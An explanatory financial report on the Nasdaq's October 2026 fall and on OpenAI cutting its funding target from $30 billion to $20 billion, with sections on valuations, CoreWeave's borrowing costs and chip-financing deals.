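# The October 2026 Nasdaq decline and the shrinking of OpenAI's funding round

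## What fell in October 2026, and by how much

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy stock index, reached a record high on 6 October 2026 and then fell for three weeks in a row. On Friday 30 October it closed 7.8% below the record. The same day, news organizations reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its private fundraising target from about $30 billion to about $20 billion.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its smaller funding round could not directly pull the index down. But the index includes companies that supply OpenAI with chips and computing power, and both the funding round and share prices rested on the expectation that AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. It is disputed whether falling share prices or OpenAI's own finances shrank the round. Analysts also disagree about what caused the fall in share prices, variously citing the cost of AI debt,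 disappointing AI revenue, oil prices, interest rates, and a move of money out of technology into other sectors.

### The two Nasdaq indexes

The Nasdaq Composite is a stock index, a single number that combines the prices of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange. It weights each company by its market value, which is the share price times the number of shares. If a company worth $5 trillion and one worth $50 billion both lose 1%, the larger one moves the index a hundred times as much.

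On 30 October, the chipmaker Intel lost 28.6% and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost only 4.2%. Nvidia still dragged down the S&P 500 more, the Associated Press reported in Salina Post's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026), because that index of about 500 large US companies also weights by market value. The 4.2% fall took $217 billion off Nvidia's value, according to a Chinese market report, 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026). Weighting by market value also means the Composite can drop sharply on a day when most shares rise. On 22 October it lost 2.6% while most US stocks gained, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

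"The Nasdaq" usually means the Nasdaq Composite, but headline writers also use the name for the Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the exchange. The Nasdaq-100 is weighted even more heavily towards the biggest technology companies, and its percentage moves differ from the Composite's. On 5 June 2026, when investors sold AI shares, the Nasdaq-100 fell 4.8% (The National, *Nasdaq 100 slides 4.8% as traders dump tech stocks*, 2026) and the Composite fell 4.18% (The News International, *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks*, 2026).

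The two indexes' levels are also close enough to confuse. On 6 October the Nasdaq-100 closed at 31,224.47, according to onvista's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and the Composite at 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Comparing that Nasdaq-100 figure with the Composite's close on 30 October would give a fall of 18.5%, more than twice the Composite's actual fall.

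The reported October loss of more than $2 trillion is for the Nasdaq-100, not the Composite. The figure comes from a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026), which also put the Nasdaq-100's fall for the month at more than 5.8%. Reuters published both numbers before noon in New York on 30 October, and selling grew heavier that afternoon, so the final loss was probably larger. The Composite fell 5.3% over the whole month, measured at the close, as 凤凰网 reported.

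The October decline, taken by itself, was not a correction, which traders conventionally define as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. A 10% fall from the 6 October record would have taken the Composite to about 24,840 points. On 30 October it closed roughly 600 points above that level and would have had to lose another 2.3% to reach it.

### Spending and private funding

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, which for AI companies and their suppliers are mostly data centers and the chips inside them. The bank J.P. Morgan expected capital expenditure on AI to total $900 billion worldwide in 2026, according to The Korea Times. A company pays for these assets early but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so it can report a profit while its cash runs down. Amazon, for example, made a profit over the summer of 2026, but its free cash flow (roughly,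 the cash its business brings in minus its capital expenditure) was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, as Salina Post reported.

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (which owns Google) are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that build their own data centers and rent out the computing power in them. Their older, profitable businesses can pay for much of the building. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out computing power for AI and borrow heavily to build it. Higher interest rates therefore tend to hurt neoclouds sooner, although by October 2026 some hyperscalers were raising outside money too.

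A private company such as OpenAI raises money in funding rounds, selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. Nasdaq shares get a new price every second of the trading day, but a private company may go months without one. The terms of its latest round are then the best public evidence of what investors think it is worth.

A company's valuation can be stated before or after counting the new money. Suppose investors agree that a company is worth $90 billion and put in $10 billion. Its pre-money valuation is $90 billion, its post-money valuation is $100 billion, and the new investors own 10%. The distinction matters when a round changes size partway through. If the pre-money valuation stays fixed and the company raises $20 billion instead of $30 billion, the post-money valuation is $10 billion lower, but the share price is the same.

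The money in a funding round also doesn't have to arrive all at once. At the first close, the first investors are committed, but others may still join, sometimes for months. The target, the amount committed at the first close and the final total can all differ, and a company can lower its target without any investor having broken a promise.

Young companies usually describe their sales as annualized revenue, which scales recent revenue, often from a single month, up to a full year. A company that took in $2 billion last month has annualized revenue of $24 billion, but if it has been growing fast, it may have taken in only $15 billion over the past twelve months. Annualized revenue is therefore a fair guide to the current pace of a business, but not to its actual revenue over the past year. It also depends on the month chosen, and multiplying an unusually good month by twelve can overstate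 even the current pace.

### From the record to 30 October

The Nasdaq set records on both Monday 5 and Tuesday 6 October. AI shares drove much of the rise, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. At the time, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, still had a "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but told clients that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed", Xinhua reported.

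The index fell about 406 points over Wednesday and Thursday. It rose 173 points on Friday 9 October and ended the week at 27,366.17, according to the Associated Press figures in CP24's *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains* (2026).

The index was already below its peak by that Friday, but it still ended the week higher because it gained more on Monday and Tuesday than it lost afterwards. The Associated Press reporter Veiga (2026), in *Wall Street stocks sink as tech sell-off rattles markets*, described the next week's loss as the Nasdaq's first in five weeks. The three losing weeks therefore begin on Monday 12 October, and their losses are measured from the close on 9 October rather than the record three days earlier.

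The later Friday closes come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026) and Salina Post. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those closes, the record close of 27,599.79 and a level of about 23,242 at the start of the year. The start-of-year level comes from subtracting the year's gain that ABC News gave for 16 October from that day's close.

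| Friday | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Change over the week | Below the 6 October record | Above the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 27,366 | gain | 0.8% | 17.7% |
| 16 October | 26,140 | −4.5% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| 23 October | 25,955 | −0.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| 30 October | 25,437 | −2.0% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

Between 9 and 30 October the index lost 1,929 points, or 7.0%. Nearly two thirds of that went in the week to 16 October.

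Three correct figures for the decline are in circulation: 7.0% over the three losing weeks, 7.8% from the record, and 5.3% for the calendar month. The monthly figure is the smallest because the index rose early in October. A fall of 5.3% to 25,437 implies that the index ended September near 26,860, so it had climbed about 2.7% before the decline began.

The S&P 500 fell 3.0% over the same three weeks, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies with less weight in technology, rose 0.2%.

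### 16, 22 and 30 October

The Nasdaq's entire net loss over the three weeks came on three days. It fell 573 points on Friday 16 October, 694 on Thursday 22 October and 748 on Friday 30 October, a total of 2,015 points. Over the other twelve trading days combined, it rose by about 86 points.

In two of the three weeks, the index was up until a single day's fall erased the gain. By the close on Wednesday 21 October it had risen 2.2% since the previous Friday, but Thursday's fall erased that gain. The following week it was up 0.9% through Thursday 29 October but ended the week down 2.0%.

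| Day | Fall | The news that reporters connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 2.1% | Chip shares dropped on doubts about how long the boom in AI building would last |
| 22 October | 2.6% | Investors worried that high interest rates would make AI data centers too costly to finance |
| 30 October | 2.9% | Intel and Amazon had published disappointing results the evening before |

All three entries concern AI, which is one reason people looking for a cause have focused on it. But the right-hand column records what journalists wrote within hours of the close, which is weak evidence of why people sold, because several things usually happen at once. On 30 October investors were also taking profits at the end of the month and ahead of the US midterm elections, according to 凤凰网. News also broke that day that hackers had stolen $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange,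 and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* listed the theft as one of the things that unsettled technology shares. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose shares trade on the Nasdaq, fell 10.6% even though its results were better than analysts had expected.

The bunching of the losses still helps in judging explanations for the decline. Anyone who attributes it to slow-moving conditions, such as a year of expensive oil, has to explain why the selling came on these three days and not on the twelve others. Company results could easily explain the selling on 30 October but are harder to connect to 16 October, two weeks earlier.

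### How bad a day was 30 October?

Reuters called the October 2026 decline the Nasdaq's biggest one-day percentage fall since 5 June 2026, in a report carried by Times of Oman, *Wall Street tumbles as AI spending concerns trigger tech selloff* (2026). But Kiplinger called it the steepest since March 2025.

Kiplinger was wrong, because the index lost 2.86% on 30 October but 4.18% on 5 June. The News International reported that the June fall was the worst since April 2025, so the index must also have fallen more on at least one day in April 2025 than it did on 30 October.

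The mistaken date was probably taken from the comparison for the month and applied to the day's fall. October was the Nasdaq's worst *month* since March 2025, as 凤凰网 and a Slovak report, Teraz.sk's *Nasdaq Composite má za sebou najhorší mesiac od marca 2025* (2026), both stated alongside the correct comparison for the day.

Reporters used the phrase "worst since June" for several different declines that October. ABC News applied it to the week that ended on 16 October, for both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500. The Straits Times applied it to the Nasdaq's fall on 22 October, and Salina Post used it in a headline about the S&P 500 on 30 October. These reports don't contradict one another. The Nasdaq's fall on 22 October was its largest since June until 30 October.

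### Against the gains of the year

The Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October, 18.7% above its level at the start of 2026. It was still up 12.5% on 16 October, after the worst week of the decline, and 9.4% on 30 October. In under four weeks the index lost about half of its gain since January.

How serious the decline looks depends on when someone bought. An investor who had held the index since the start of the year was still well ahead at the end of October, with a higher return than many full years produce, while one who bought at the peak was down 7.8%. The three losing weeks took the index back to a level it had passed on its way to the record. The record itself had come after a much worse single day in June.

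That June episode makes the size of the October fall a poor guide to what would follow. The index lost 4.18% in one session on worries about AI shares, but four months later it stood at an all-time high. After the October fall, a 264-point rise on Friday 6 November did not erase the losses of the preceding days, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*, and the Nasdaq ended a fourth week lower.

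## How OpenAI's funding round shrank

While the Nasdaq was falling, OpenAI was trying to sell new shares privately, and investors wanted fewer of them than it had hoped. The company lowered the price, then cut the size of the round. At the start of December 2026, it still hadn't found buyers for all of the smaller round.

### The March 2026 round

OpenAI had finished its previous round less than six months before it began this one. On 31 March 2026 it announced $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion (*OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*, 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of this, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The remaining $12 billion or so included more than $3 billion from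 individuals who bought through their banks.

Amazon would pay $35 billion of its share of the $122 billion March round only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. OpenAI has since put off going public until 2027, so unless it has reached the milestone, more than a quarter of the round is still unpaid.

The March round grew before it closed. In late February OpenAI had disclosed investments of $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). It then raised another $12 billion at the same pre-money valuation, since $730 billion plus the $122 billion total equals the final valuation of $852 billion. Several earlier OpenAI rounds had also raised more than expected, according to a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模*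 (2026). A shrinking round was therefore unusual for the company.

### The September pitch

Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approached OpenAI in September and proposed a new round, according to *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026), which drew on CNBC's reporting. OpenAI presented the money as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. In June it had filed confidentially to go public, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the timing "ill-advised".

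The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI itself set out to raise $30 billion. The two versions are compatible, because a few Gulf investors could have proposed a deal and OpenAI could then have tried to build a larger one around it. By early October, UAE funds had discussed investing up to $10 billion between them, a third of the target, according to Bloomberg as cited in a Thai news report, RYT9's *OpenAI เจรจากองทุน UAE ระดมทุนรอบใหม่ 3 หมื่นล้านดอลลาร์*. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also talking to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager.

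News reports differ on the valuation OpenAI originally sought. In mid-September the reported figure was $1.2 trillion (Hilotin, *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*). On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI aimed to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. In November two investors said OpenAI had at first wanted $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

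The gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion is too wide to come from mixing up pre-money and post-money figures, since adding $30 billion to $1.4 trillion gives only $1.43 trillion. OpenAI may have named different prices to different investors. The Financial Times wrote of "at least" $1.4 trillion, which fits both figures. Most accounts of the later cut start from $1.4 trillion.

### The price fell first

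On Thursday 22 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had lowered the round's valuation by $150 billion, to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that documents seen by the Financial Times showed some investors had resisted the higher figure.

The amount had not yet changed. CNBC reported the same day that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion and wanted investors to sign by the end of the following week, but that the final size had not been decided.

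The deadline was Friday 30 October. That day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, and that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The first close was expected to bring in less than even the new target. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original target (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

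HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that CNBC confirmed the $20 billion target on the Saturday. It puts the amount secured so far at about $11 billion, which is 37% of $30 billion and consistent with the Journal's "less than half".

OpenAI lowered its asking price on or before 22 October, but by 30 October it had still not raised $30 billion. It then reduced the amount it was trying to raise and kept the price the same.

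### The investors and the Gulf computing deal

The Financial Times expected investors from the UAE to be the largest backers, among them MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. The US investment firm Coatue also planned to take part, as did the venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

Two investors told Reuters on 6 November, when the first part of the round closed, that MGX and SoftBank had taken part in it. A Chinese report from the same day, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, gives a rough idea of the sums. The UAE group had promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions.

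That would be a modest contribution from Coatue, which CNBC had described as leading the round with the UAE investors. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms but doesn't have to invest the most. Nobody has published a breakdown of the $11 billion, but these sums suggest that a large part of it came from the Gulf.

Most of the expected investors already owned OpenAI shares. Every firm mentioned so far in connection with the autumn round, except Founders Fund, appears in OpenAI's March list of investors. That list also includes funds affiliated with BlackRock, but the Financial Times did not include BlackRock among the names it gave on 30 October and 1 December. Newspapers rarely list every investor in a round, so BlackRock may still have joined.

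Amazon and Nvidia are also absent from those names. The March round came to $122 billion, compared with a target of $20 billion in the autumn, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had supplied $110 billion of the March total. All the other investors together had committed about $12 billion. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion mainly from these other investors, two and a half times what they had committed in March. The $11 billion it received, a little of it from SoftBank, was close to what the same kinds of investors had committed in March.

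One person told CNBC that OpenAI was also negotiating a separate agreement for more computing capacity in the UAE. The Financial Times later reported that the funding deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. OpenAI could take the money without using that option.

In February, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, thirty times the reduced target for the round. If OpenAI used the option, some of the money from the UAE could go back there as rent. The March round was similar, because Amazon sells OpenAI cloud computing and Nvidia sells it chips. An investor who also hopes to win OpenAI as a customer may accept a share price that a purely financial investor would refuse.

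### Money promised and money received

The $11 billion appears to be cash. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that investors wired the money to OpenAI on 6 November. A week earlier, news organizations had described the same sum only as secured. At that stage, investors had not paid the other $9 billion of the target, and no one had reported that they had promised it.

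OpenAI has said little about the round in public. On 31 October it had not confirmed that the round existed, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). About a week later its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed that a round was open and said that its valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). That is consistent with a valuation of $1.25 trillion, since one and a half times March's $852 billion is $1.278 trillion.

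The target, the $11 billion, the sums from each investor and the Gulf option all come from unnamed sources. Such sources often have an interest in the deal, as when an investor who is still bargaining gains if others believe demand is weak. But Bloomberg, CNBC, the Financial Times and Reuters each cited their own sources and agreed on the $1.25 trillion price, and Bloomberg and Reuters agreed on the $11 billion. The main figures are therefore fairly reliable, even though OpenAI has not published them.

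### Where the round stood in early December

On 6 November OpenAI still expected to finish the round in two parts within weeks, 钛媒体 reported. It had hoped to finish before its rival Anthropic sold shares to the public, because the two companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic went public later that month, while the second part of OpenAI's round was still open.

On Tuesday 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, citing six people familiar with the fundraising. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the amount secured was still about $11 billion. It had also been about $11 billion on 2 November, so a month of further selling had made no visible difference.

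Some of the remaining money was supposed to come from wealthy individuals and family offices, private firms that each manage one family's fortune. The Financial Times had reported in October that individuals would be able to buy in later at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. Individuals had invested a significant amount in March, and another $3 billion from them would fill a third of the gap.

By December the round's prospects looked worse. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. 金融界 adds that the adviser had never had such a response to an AI lab's funding round. One adviser sees only a small part of the market, but the account of arm twisting fits the list of investors, most of whom were already shareholders.

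As of 2 December, the round was still open, with $11 billion raised and up to $9 billion left to raise. OpenAI had also moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Is $1.25 trillion pre-money or post-money?

CNBC reported on 22 October that the $1.25 trillion did not include the new money, which makes it a pre-money valuation. Dina and a Chinese summary of the CNBC report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), repeat this. But according to HedgeCo.Net, the Financial Times gave $1.25 trillion as the post-money valuation on 30 October.

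If CNBC is right, raising the full $20 billion would take OpenAI's valuation to $1.27 trillion. If the post-money version is right, investors are valuing the company at $1.23 trillion before the new money. The share prices implied by the two versions differ by about 1.6%. Both versions could be exact only if OpenAI lowered the share price again between 22 and 30 October, which no one has reported.

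The lower valuation is probably pre-money. Bloomberg's September figure of $1.4 trillion was pre-money, so the reported cut of $150 billion would then be the difference between two pre-money valuations. A pre-money valuation also suits a round that closes in parts. With a fixed post-money valuation, the share price depends on the total raised, which the investors who paid on 6 November could not have known.

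### The size of the two cuts

The amount OpenAI sought fell by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion. The proposed valuation fell by about 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, or by 17% if OpenAI really began at $1.5 trillion.

The table treats $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion as pre-money figures and adds the new money to each before working out the stake.

| Terms | New money | Pre-money valuation | Stake sold |
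|---|---|---|---|
| September pitch | $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | 2.1% |
| 22 October | up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | 2.3% |
| 30 October | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1.6% |
| Received by 6 November | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |

If $1.25 trillion is instead the post-money figure, $20 billion buys exactly 1.6%, so for the current target the dispute makes no practical difference.

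Under the 22 October terms, OpenAI would have sold a larger stake than it had planned in September to raise the same amount. After the second cut, it was offering about a quarter fewer shares than in September, at a price per share about 11% lower.

Investors have paid the new price for less than 1% of OpenAI, so the $1.25 trillion valuation is limited evidence of what the whole company is worth. It applies that price to all the other shares, whose owners have not sold and might not find buyers at that level. The unsold $9 billion suggests that demand at this price was thin even for another 0.7% of the company.

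### Why it was not a "down round"

In a down round, a company sells new shares for less than investors paid in the previous round. Down rounds have a bad reputation because they leave earlier investors with a loss on paper and often trigger clauses that give those investors extra shares, which dilutes the stakes of founders and staff.

OpenAI's valuation fell only relative to the $1.4 trillion it had asked for. Nobody is known to have bought shares at that valuation, so nobody is known to have lost money when OpenAI gave up on it. Investors had last agreed to a price in March.

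Comparing the old post-money valuation with the new pre-money one shows roughly how the share price changed between two rounds, because both cover the shares that existed after the first round and before the second. By this measure, OpenAI's valuation rose 47%, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion. If $1.25 trillion is the post-money figure, the rise is 44%. The share price rose somewhat less, because OpenAI also pays its staff partly in stock, which increases the number of shares. But a down round would have required a pre-money valuation below about $852 billion, nearly a third less than the valuation at which investors bought in November.

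The same comparison works for the earlier rounds, using the amounts and post-money valuations that The Energy Mag lists.

| Round | New money | Pre-money | Post-money | Rise since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $150 billion | $157 billion | |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion | 66% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion | 143% |
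| Autumn 2026, if filled | $20 billion | $1,250 billion | $1,270 billion | 47% |

The autumn rise was the smallest of the three and the slowest per month. It was 47% over about eight months, counting from February, when OpenAI set the price for the March round. The other two were 66% over five months and 143% over about eleven. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the autumn rise would have been 64%.

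Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at less than the autumn price of $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved. A listing at $1 trillion, for instance, would leave those who bought in November with a loss of about a fifth, while those who bought in March would still have a gain.

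## The view that the cost of borrowing drove the fall

Many reporters covering the October selling blamed debt. Companies were building AI data centers with borrowed money, lenders had started to charge more for it, and investors sold shares of the companies that owed the most. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) attributed that week's losses to worries about heavy AI borrowing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026) linked the losses to fears that indebted AI companies would not become profitable soon enough to repay their loans.

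The cost of borrowing explains the collapse in the shares of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, quite well. It explains the fall in the Nasdaq less well, because most of the index's value is in companies that can comfortably afford their debts.

### How higher rates can sink a neocloud

A neocloud usually starts with a contract to rent computing power to an AI company for several years. It borrows against that contract and the chips it is about to buy. The rent has to cover electricity and other running costs, pay the interest, and repay the loan before the chips are obsolete.

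A growing neocloud rarely gets out of debt. Its chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and it must spend heavily to replace them, according to critics cited in Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). It takes out new loans to repay old ones and buy more chips, each time at whatever rate lenders demand.

A bond's yield is the return a buyer would earn at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The higher yield is a good guide to what CoreWeave would have to offer on new bonds, although it did not raise the interest the company pays on the June bonds.

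Suppose a neocloud has to refinance $1 billion. It will repay the money in equal yearly installments over five years, because after that its chips will be worth little. Its computing brings in $280 million a year after running costs.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment to lenders | Left over from $280 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $257 million | $23 million |
| 12.4% | $280 million | nothing |
| 15% | $298 million | −$18 million |

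At 15% interest, the neocloud loses money every year, even though it has kept all its customers and charges them the same rent. The chips earn about 12.4% a year on the money invested in them, so borrowing at a higher rate to buy them loses money.

Raising the interest rate from 9% to 15% increases the yearly payment by only 16%, but that increase eliminates the profit. Shareholders get what is left after the company pays its lenders, so an indebted company's shares can fall much further than its bonds.

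### CoreWeave's shares and bonds

Reuters reported that CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt in mid-October. EconoTimes put the company's total debt on 30 June at $35.6 billion. If the two figures cover the same kinds of debt, CoreWeave added about $14 billion in three and a half months.

In August CoreWeave had raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure to between $35 billion and $39 billion, while analysts expected it to take in nearly $13 billion of revenue and lose $2.13 billion. Because it planned to spend about three times its expected revenue, it needed still more money from lenders and shareholders to cover the difference.

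*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on Wednesday 14 October, their worst day since February. On Thursday they were down another 6% before the market opened but ended the day 5.9% higher, according to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses as AI borrowing concerns*. They fell 12% on Friday 16 October, bringing the loss over five sessions to about 25%.

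The bonds fell too, and the yield on one of them briefly passed 16% on Thursday. The average yield on speculative-grade or "junk" bonds, which rating agencies consider risky, was 8.41% that Wednesday, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Investors wanted over six percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave than to a typical junk-rated company.

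Investors can also insure a bond against default. The annual price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached about 1,000 basis points, or $1 million for every $10 million of bonds. Reuters reported that this price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

That 63% is roughly the chance of default that the price of the insurance implies if lenders would lose half their money in a default. If they would lose 60%, a common assumption, the same price implies about 57%. Sellers of insurance also charge for taking on risk, so both numbers probably overstate the chance of default that investors expected.

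John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates". Phillips and Peck also pointed to several delayed stock market listings, including that of Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia. Selling shares is the usual alternative to borrowing, so the delays suggest that companies were finding it harder to raise money by either method.

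CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, disagreed. In a memo to staff, he wrote that the company's signed contracts more than covered its debts and that markets sometimes act "irrationally". The contracts have some value to lenders, but customers pay over years, and CoreWeave must spend some of that money running the data centers before it can repay debt. The contracts also depend on customers being able to pay, and some of the largest buyers of AI computing, such as OpenAI, lose money.

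### The Goldman Sachs warnings

Hyperscalers spend far more than neoclouds on building AI infrastructure, and in 2026 they too borrowed on a scale that worried the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

Its first warning came in July, when Goldman bond trader Jeffrey Papai wrote that buyers were struggling to absorb the $75 billion of AI-related bonds sold over the previous month, according to 赵 in *AI债务泡沫要破了？*. Papai wrote that straining the market had previously taken more than $75 billion of new bonds, but now $25 billion was enough.

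Bond prices at the time supported this view, because lenders were raising what they charged for risk mainly for the big spenders on AI. The usual measure of that charge is the credit spread, the difference between a company's bond yield and the yield on government bonds. In one July week the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds widened by 0.12 percentage points and that on Meta's by 0.16, while the average for investment-grade companies, those with good credit ratings, widened by only 0.02.

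Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman, issued another warning at the start of November. 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017 less than a day after Goldman had judged that Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter.

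Goldman gave two reasons for the rush. The five companies' combined capital expenditure over the summer had exceeded what their businesses brought in. Some were also raising money early for 2027 because they knew lenders might not stay willing to lend.

To sell these bonds, companies had to offer buyers slightly more than their existing bonds yielded. In early November this extra yield averaged 0.18 percentage points on AI-related bonds, compared with about 0.08 since the start of 2025. Other borrowers paid less than an extra 0.07 points.

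The extra interest cost is small for companies of this size. An additional 0.10 percentage points on $67 billion comes to $67 million a year, and a full percentage point would come to $670 million. The five companies' bond sales equaled 36% of their capital expenditure for 2026, implying a total of about $820 billion in capital expenditure. No plausible change in the interest rate on their new bonds would have reduced their profits much in October.

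Lynam's more serious concern is how much lenders will supply. In July she estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $510 billion more before they owed as much as the big American banks. Goldman expects them to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027 alone, which would use up most of that amount. It also expects another $300 billion of loans to go to AI projects. If lenders reach a limit, the hyperscalers will have to build less or find other money, and chipmakers will sell fewer chips. Chipmakers' shareholders have reason to care about that well before it happens.

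The Nasdaq reached a record in October despite Goldman's July warning, and Goldman's November report came too late to have caused the October fall. The warning and the report show that the strain was real and had lasted for months, but not why investors would have reacted to it on 16 or 22 October in particular.

### Chipmakers that lend to their customers

Debt also connects OpenAI to chipmakers that can easily pay their own bills. OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would charge it high interest. A richer company can help by arranging the loan or by promising to repay it if OpenAI can't.

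In July Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for an Ohio data center that a SoftBank subsidiary would build and OpenAI wanted to rent. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) explained that the developer could borrow on better terms if Nvidia guaranteed the rent. The talks also covered $350 billion of financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would be using its own credit to help a customer pay for a building full of Nvidia chips.

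By late August Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion (Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The cut reduced the risk to Nvidia's shareholders but left OpenAI and its landlord with more money to raise on their own credit.

On 8 October, two days after the Nasdaq's record, news broke that Broadcom was in talks to arrange loans to help OpenAI buy the custom AI chips the two companies design together. 龙, in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, cites Bloomberg and puts the amount at about $30 billion. 智通财经's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) puts it at more than $50 billion and reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were discussing taking part. The talks were at an early stage, so the sources may have described different versions of the plan.

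Several other borrowers were looking for chip money at the same time.

| Who would use the chips | Amount | Progress by 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (from Broadcom) | $30 billion to over $50 billion | Early talks |
| Anthropic (from Broadcom) | $60 billion | Banks had begun inviting other lenders to join |
| SpaceX (from Nvidia) | $40 billion | In talks, with completion not expected until 2027 |
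| Oracle | Not reported | In talks with Apollo and Goldman Sachs |

The three known amounts total at least $130 billion. When many borrowers approach the same lenders at once, the lenders can ask for higher interest rates. CoreWeave's yields jumped in the week after this news, which is the best evidence that the supply of AI debt affected prices in October.

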